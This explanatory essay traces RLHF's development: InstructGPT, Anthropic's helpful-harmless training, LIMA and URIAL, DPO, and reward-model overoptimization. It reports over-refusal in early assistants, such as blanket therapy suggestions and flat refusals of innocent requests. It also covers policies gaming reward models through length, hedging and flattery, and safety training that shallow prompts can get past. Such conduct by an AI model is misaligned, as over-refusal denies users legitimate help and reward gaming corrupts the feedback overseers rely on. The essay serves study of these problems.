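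Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. For the very first version, labelers had to write the prompts themselves, because people using plain GPT-3 rarely gave it instructions. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing, and over 96% of all the prompts were in English. The three stages of training used separate sets:

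- about 13,000 prompts with answers written by labelers, for supervised fine-tuning;
- 33,000 prompts with labelers' rankings of several answers, for the reward model;
- 31,000 prompts with no human labels, for reinforcement learning.

At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, the second set yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

The team trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The table shows how the largest InstructGPT did in direct comparisons with other models of the same size.

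| Compared with | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The 71% is the more informative of the first two figures. A base model often fails because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request, and a few-shot prompt makes this less likely by putting worked examples first. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find the best such prompt, so the few-shot baseline was a serious attempt to get good answers from GPT-3.

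FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, far more than the 13,000 example answers used for InstructGPT. The resulting models performed about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and slightly worse than a model trained only with InstructGPT's first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Against that model, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27%.

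Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that such collections mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. InstructGPT had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same kind of customer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the right prompts matter, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning helps. The 73% result is a better test of reinforcement learning, though the later stages also used more human data.

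InstructGPT also made up details less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarizing a document. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less clear. The paper's introduction describes truthful and informative answers as about twice as common as with GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvements small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

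Two checks support the main result. Labelers who had not produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced it. InstructGPT also kept its lead on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, even though those prompts should have favored GPT-3. However, the labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted, and nobody asked the customers whether they were satisfied.

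Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day.) According to Ouyang and colleagues, the total cost, including data collection and experimental runs, was also a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Some engineering problems remained. For example, reward models with 175 billion parameters were unstable to train, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout.

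This counts strongly against the prediction that human feedback would be too expensive for open-ended tasks. Labeling was still slow and needed a lot of supervision, as Christiano had expected in 2015, but 40 people could produce enough labels to change how a model responded to nearly any request.

### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning on preferences alone lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss would tempt developers to use more capable models that nobody had trained to behave well.

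Their remedy was the text-prediction term in the training objective. For every answer the policy wrote during reinforcement learning, training also included eight samples from GPT-3's original training data. At each step the program calculated one adjustment to raise the reward and another to improve text prediction, multiplied the second by 27.8, and applied the sum. This reduced the performance losses on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labelers' preferences. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

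The team also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, but it reduced the reward a lot, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. One plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities that those prompts rarely use. Training on ordinary text covers a much wider range of abilities, but, as Ouyang and colleagues noted, the pretraining text contains some of the behavior that fine-tuning is meant to remove.

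### What InstructGPT did not fix

InstructGPT showed no less social bias than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences designed to expose stereotypes. The team measured how strongly each model favored one sentence of a pair over the other. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT scored worse, apparently because it became more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

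When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic, and when prompted to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. One explanation for all three results is that training mainly made the model better at following instructions.

The model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the training data contained too few such questions, and thought that deliberately collecting difficult examples could greatly reduce the problem. InstructGPT also struggled with requests that set several conditions at once, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It often hedged even when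 a question had a clear answer.

InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest limitation. They had not tried to prevent this. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers left refusals for later work because the right response depends on context. For example, someone building a filter for abusive messages may have a good reason to ask for some. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests.

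InstructGPT therefore provides little evidence about the 2018 prediction that unacceptable behavior would be hard to rule out. It does show that a model can become much better at following instructions without becoming more likely to refuse harmful ones.

### Training for harmlessness as well

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, addressed refusals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, labelers asked for assistance with any text-based task and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, labelers tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and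 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and trained models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The model trained on both kinds of data was still very helpful, and it was much less harmful and far harder to provoke than the model trained only on helpfulness. Labelers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warned that many of the prompts were easy. They also said they had studied average behavior, not the worst case, which was the subject of the 2018 prediction.

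Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, as one would expect when the most helpful reply to a harmful request is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on data for only one goal did significantly worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost only 1.5%.

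The worry about refusing innocent requests was justified. Many early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the data. Labelers had picked the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. The team recommended that others ask labelers to pick the best reply instead, so that a model could learn to explain what was wrong with a request.

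Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human feedback to train an initial helpful model, but took feedback on harmlessness from an AI system. Other developers widely used the original comparisons. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counted more than 200 models trained on it and noted that it was still unclear how much the data made models less harmful.

The findings on social bias resemble InstructGPT's. Training made the model's language more positive about every racial and religious group the team tested, but its gender biases closely tracked those of the underlying language model.

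Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found an alignment tax only in their smaller models. Those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost ability on standard tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion did better than their base models when given no examples and about equally well when given a few. They called this improvement an "alignment bonus". They got it without mixing in ordinary text during reinforcement learning, and with a KL penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. However, of the four tests on which Ouyang and colleagues had reported losses, Anthropic used only HellaSwag to compare general ability, so large models trained this way may also have lost some skill at translation or reading comprehension.

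The forum post *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites the Anthropic result and argues that AI companies adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. That seems right as far as usefulness goes, since people strongly preferred the models trained with RLHF. The evidence that RLHF increased the models' underlying ability is weaker. In Anthropic's coding tests, RLHF modestly improved the largest model, but the same model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF version when the prompt included a couple of examples.

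## Why was instruction following easier than many expected?

Four features of InstructGPT's training could explain why a modest amount of human feedback achieved so much:

- The base model already knew how to do the tasks, and knew the words people use to ask for them.
- Training started from a policy that wrote fluently, and the KL penalty kept it near that start.
- Each episode was a single answer with a single score.
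- Comparing answers is easier than writing them.

All four explanations could be true, and most results fit several of them. The most useful test is InstructGPT's handling of code and of languages other than English, because its training barely covered either.

### Where labelers taught almost nothing

When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied in French with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list in a Python function was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

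The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. It often replied in English to requests in other languages, and GPT-3 answered the Python question about half the time. So the examples show that instruction following can extend beyond the training data, but not how reliably it does.

InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French and answer questions about Python fits the idea that the base model already had the abilities it needed. Labelers usually skipped items they lacked the expertise to judge, so they can't have taught the model much Python. When GPT-3 was asked in French for a story set in the distant past, it replied with more story prompts, also in French and set in distant times, as if the request were one item in a list. Training changed what the model did with a request, and the change carried over to French.

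A competent starting policy also matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy sometimes produces. A model that answers a question half the time produces answers that can be rewarded, while a new Atari agent rarely does anything worth rewarding. There is less evidence that staying close to the starting policy was important. French-to-English translation got worse during reinforcement learning despite the KL penalty, and Anthropic's team used a penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

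Short episodes can't be the main reason that models learned to follow instructions, because labelers already preferred the supervised fine-tuned model to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and supervised fine-tuning has no episodes. Single-answer episodes do make reinforcement learning easier, since the algorithm doesn't have to work out which of a thousand earlier moves caused a good result.

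Similarly, the ease of comparing answers helps explain why OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to far more prompts than they wrote answers for, but it doesn't explain success on code, where labelers made few comparisons.

### A thousand examples

If the base model already has the abilities it needs to follow instructions, a small amount of training should bring them out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

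"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a pretrained model could learn to respond like a helpful assistant from a small set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or human preference comparisons. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

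Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

In further tests on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve results, but better answers and more varied questions did. Some skills, such as conversation, need little data. LIMA was first trained without dialogues, and in six of ten test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training data, excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

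LIMA's results support the 2018 guess by Leike and colleagues that broadly capable agents might need less feedback, but its 1,000 training examples did not make it a dependable product. Zhou and colleagues reported that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Writing the examples also took considerable mental effort, and the team thought this would be difficult to scale up.

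### Assistants without any training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence of what tuning changes. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2, the tuned model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they were concentrated near the start of the answer.

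This measurement makes the two models look more alike than they are in use. The base model is always given the tuned model's earlier words, and a good opening may be most of what it needs to continue well. If it had to write the whole response itself, it might repeat the question or invent new ones.

Lin and colleagues then tried using a prompt to supply the good opening. Their method, URIAL, puts a short set of rules and three example answers before the user's question, without changing the weights. On the team's own test, two strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their tuned versions.

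The result did not hold up well on other models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations with answers scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn: prompted / tuned | Second turn: prompted / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
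| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

The top two rows show models that Lin and colleagues had tested. On the newer or stronger models, prompting did fairly well on the first turn but badly on the second, partly because URIAL's examples contain only one turn each. Adding second turns to the examples raised the second-turn score of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its tuned version's 7.73.

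Zhao and colleagues also found that a base model could do quite well without examples. When it sampled tokens with little randomness, one version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. Tuned models performed about equally well at any level of randomness, so training is valuable partly because it makes good answers dependable.

Another reason for caution about these experiments is that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on text written by other language models, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out. If so, they may have picked up an assistant's manner from existing assistants, which GPT-3 could not have done in 2020.

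### What a little training leaves out

Several researchers who responded to the superficial alignment hypothesis agreed that models can learn style with little training, but questioned what else they can learn that way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers to a broad mix of questions did not raise scores above the base model's on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving. The fine-tuned models had learned to sound confident and well organized, and the crowd workers often missed their errors.

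This supports the hypothesis in one way, since a larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data. But it also weakens the evidence from LIMA, which rests largely on the same kind of judgment by crowd workers. Relying on easy comparisons also has a drawback, because people may be comparing style.

Training can also teach more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in format level off after about 100 examples, while accuracy on mathematics and multi-step questions keeps rising with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as what a model could gain by retraining only its final layer, and found that reasoning needed more than that.

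Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argued that people were disagreeing partly because nobody had defined "superficial". They proposed measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the measure is

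$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes it contains. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team looked for short programs that worked. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 72% on school math problems. On a test of instruction following, every base model they tried reached its best score with a program of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

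The team then compared different stages of one model's training. With random weights, the best program they found scored 27% on the instruction test, and after pretraining the best scored 69%. After post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), programs longer than about 10,000 bits did little better than shorter ones. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible. The claim about post-training is less certain, because the post-training data included training examples for both tests.

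This answers part of the criticism. A small amount of added information can produce good performance, while the last few points on a hard task may take much more, and both sides can accept this. The important result for explaining InstructGPT's success is that following ordinary instructions takes little added information.

Safety training can be superficial in a less welcome sense. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Both training methods allow this because people don't naturally write example answers that start to comply and then refuse, and reinforcement learning only scores answers the policy writes, which soon all begin with a refusal. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2018 prediction of behavior that mostly matches the training but has strange exceptions.

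Later work suggests better training can reduce the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs that a model recognizes harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even when the model keeps writing. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method did, including deep into the answer.

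Other research from 2026 examines where the assistant's character comes from. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two tuned models that corresponds to acting as an assistant. When the researchers pushed the matching base models in that direction and had them describe themselves, the models tended to describe helpful kinds of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If this is right, labelers did not have to build a helpful character from nothing. However, one of the two base models was Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data may already have included plenty of chatbot text.

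### Which method deserves the credit?

In early 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. They cared because safety researchers had developed RLHF, and if it had made chatbots commercially viable, those researchers had helped start a race between companies.

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, that the public could now talk to it directly and for free, and that many people were discovering all at once how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited comparisons he had seen in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which used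 RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning.

Habryka answered that a company also needs to stop its chatbot from saying terrible things, and that good examples for this are hard to write. Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka, relying on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained Bing without RLHF, took this as evidence that supervised training alone could not produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Bing repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not.

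Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about facts and partly about what to measure. Christiano compared typical answers, while Habryka was more worried about the worst ones.

The evidence on typical answers mostly supports Christiano, though it shows a real advantage for RLHF. In the cleanest comparison, from 2022, labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a supervised model built on the same GPT-3. That is more than a modest gap, but InstructGPT had also learned from more human data, and its reinforcement learning run used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. LIMA's results against DaVinci003 point the other way, but the two had different base models. Lin and colleagues found that a tuned model's token fell outside the base model's three most likely tokens only about 5% to 7% of the time, whether or not the tuning had included RLHF.

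There is less evidence about the worst answers. LIMA's weakness under hostile prompts fits Habryka's view, but its training data had only 13 safety examples, so it's a poor test of what careful supervised training could do. A fair test would train the same base model with each method on equally good data and count serious failures, which none of these comparisons did.

### The trouble with PPO

The difficulties that did arise were mostly in engineering. Training with PPO involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model predicts the score from the text so far, and the algorithm uses this prediction to measure whether an answer is going better or worse than expected.

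The policy learns from its own answers, so an error in any of these networks changes what the policy writes and therefore what it trains on next. Mistakes are easier to find in supervised fine-tuning because the examples stay the same. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes RLHF as more complex than supervised learning, unstable in training and highly sensitive to settings.

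For InstructGPT, OpenAI started the value model as a copy of the reward model. Its largest reward models were unstable, so they were also less suitable as starting points for the value model.

An apparently minor choice about how to group the training data also mattered a lot. When a labeler ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. With all the pairs shuffled together, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times and overfitted (learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) in a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also reduced computation, because the network processed nine answers instead of 36 pairs.

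These difficulties didn't stop well-funded labs, but they made the method hard for others to use. One bug had delayed a spare-time reproduction of the 2017 experiments by months, and language models require the same kind of training loop with much larger networks.

### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It uses an ordinary supervised loss to train a policy on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

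The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Normally one knows the reward $r$ and looks for the policy. DPO solves the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

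The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the gap into the reward model's loss, with the policy $\pi$ being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

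where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other. Everything in this formula is a probability that the policy or the reference model can calculate directly. The policy acts as its own reward model, in that it gives an answer a high score by making it more likely than the reference model does.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the predicted chance that the labeler picks $y_w$ is 50%. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the gap between the two answers' rewards becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance rises to 53%. A predicted chance of 73% requires the policy to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a shift this large, because a long answer's probability is the product of hundreds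 of token probabilities.

DPO requires running two networks, the policy and the frozen reference model. In its basic form, it trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO keeps generating new ones and scoring them. If the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the data, the data has no comparisons covering them unless someone collects more. The derivation also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that training reaches the ideal policy, but neither assumption is exactly true. DPO policies can overoptimize even without a separate reward model to exploit.

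### How developers combine the methods in 2026

Developers still use other methods besides DPO. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still describes supervised fine-tuning followed by a reward model and reinforcement learning. Many developers now use several methods in turn. Olmo 3, an open model whose makers also released its data and code, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (automatic checks, such as a unit test or a known answer). These stages use, in order, examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, and tests of whether an answer is correct.

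Developers also deliberately train a model's personality. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as using the same methods for a narrower aim, shaping the traits and manner a model shows in every conversation. Developers filter stock phrases such as "Certainly" out of the training data and use AI-written examples in the style of Constitutional AI. As of mid-2026 they had published little about how they do this, so outsiders know much less about the training of the leading assistants than they knew about InstructGPT's.

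## Did models exploit the reward model as feared?

Language models did exploit their reward models, much as the endless rallies in Pong had suggested they would. The results were sometimes bizarre when researchers kept training long after it had stopped helping. Developers normally stopped well before that, so users mostly saw milder effects, with answers that were too long, too hedged or too full of lists.

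### Better summaries, then worse ones

Overoptimization is training against a reward model past the point where higher scores reflect better behavior. Stiennon and colleagues measured it on their Reddit summarizer in 2020. They trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training, labelers' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

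One heavily trained policy's summary of a post about a man's wish to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for a change of "policy". Its summaries of unrelated posts, one about a work password and one about old scars, used many of the same phrases and misspellings. The summaries were long and badly written, but a reader could still tell roughly what each post was about.

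The same thing happened when the team optimized summaries for ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring such curves precisely requires very many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer with the higher score. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy to raise the proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really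 improving.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights: the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favorite. A larger $n$ means a harder search for a high score. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy follows from $n$ alone:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

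With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the original policy's reward set to zero, two simple formulas described the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

In best-of-$n$ sampling, $a$ is how fast the true reward rises at first. In both formulas, $b$ is how strongly the curve bends back down.

Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ (invented values). In best-of-$n$ sampling, the true reward peaks at 0.83, when $d = a/2b$, or 1.67. The KL divergence at that point is 2.8, equivalent to choosing the best of about 43 answers. The true reward returns to zero at $d = a/b$, or 3.33, equivalent to choosing the best of about 180,000. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 180,000 would therefore give no more true reward than taking the first answer, even though the chosen answer's proxy score would be far higher.

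The reinforcement learning curve turns downward more gradually. With the same invented values, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 106 and returns to zero at about 786. Real values of $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods, so the heights of these two curves aren't comparable. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve answers and to make them worse. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized.

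Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They also varied the main ingredients:

- Larger reward models made $b$ smaller, so the true reward peaked higher and later. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed.
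- More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times didn't help, while four times as much new data helped a lot.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better. The two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize more.

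For the true reward to fall instead of leveling off, the proxy's errors usually have to be systematic. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus random noise, and the two varied equally, each extra point on the proxy would still bring half a point of real improvement, because high-scoring answers would be partly good and partly lucky. An example of a systematic error is length. Longer answers may be better within the range that the reward model saw in training, while an extremely long answer is worse. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to errors of this kind.

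Their description of the effect of data was less exact. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this effect again using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. As the number of comparisons $M$ increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow in line with $\log M$.

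The slow growth is better established than the exact formula, since $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, and they used no human labels.

A more basic limitation of using a gold model is that it treats the labels as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment can't capture cases where labelers choose something that only appears to be what they want, such as the robot hand's fake grasp in 2017. Several of the problems users noticed were closer to this kind.

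### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues had already found signs that their reward models favored longer summaries. They had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When an edit also shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

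Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on closeness to a target length, instead of the learned reward.

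| Data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. However, AI judges decided the win rates, and they may favor long answers. PPO with a length reward also evidently changed more than length. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it beat an ordinary answer only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training. They suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to write more descriptively to get longer.

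The bias toward longer answers was small in the preference data. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the preferences in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But many of the other comparisons were hard to learn from, and the reward models' most confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favor the longer answer. Policy training then amplified the bias, most of all on WebGPT, where answers became more than twice as long.

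Removing the length bias was hard, and no single remedy worked on all three datasets. On WebGPT, balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, balancing worked well. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat standard PPO 57% of the time.

### Hedges and lists

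When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed unknown factors, such as the cannonball's density, before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected they had partly caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may then have favored cautious answers even to easy questions, and the reward model may have learned to score such answers highly.

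If that is right, the reward model correctly learned what labelers preferred, and the fault lay in what the researchers had asked them to prefer. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would have made the hedging worse.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor such surface features more than people do. It covered length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions, strengthening the feature while changing little else. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

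People mildly disliked the exaggerated versions (the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model tended to favor them (+0.36). Across the features, models and people disagreed on about 39% of pairs.

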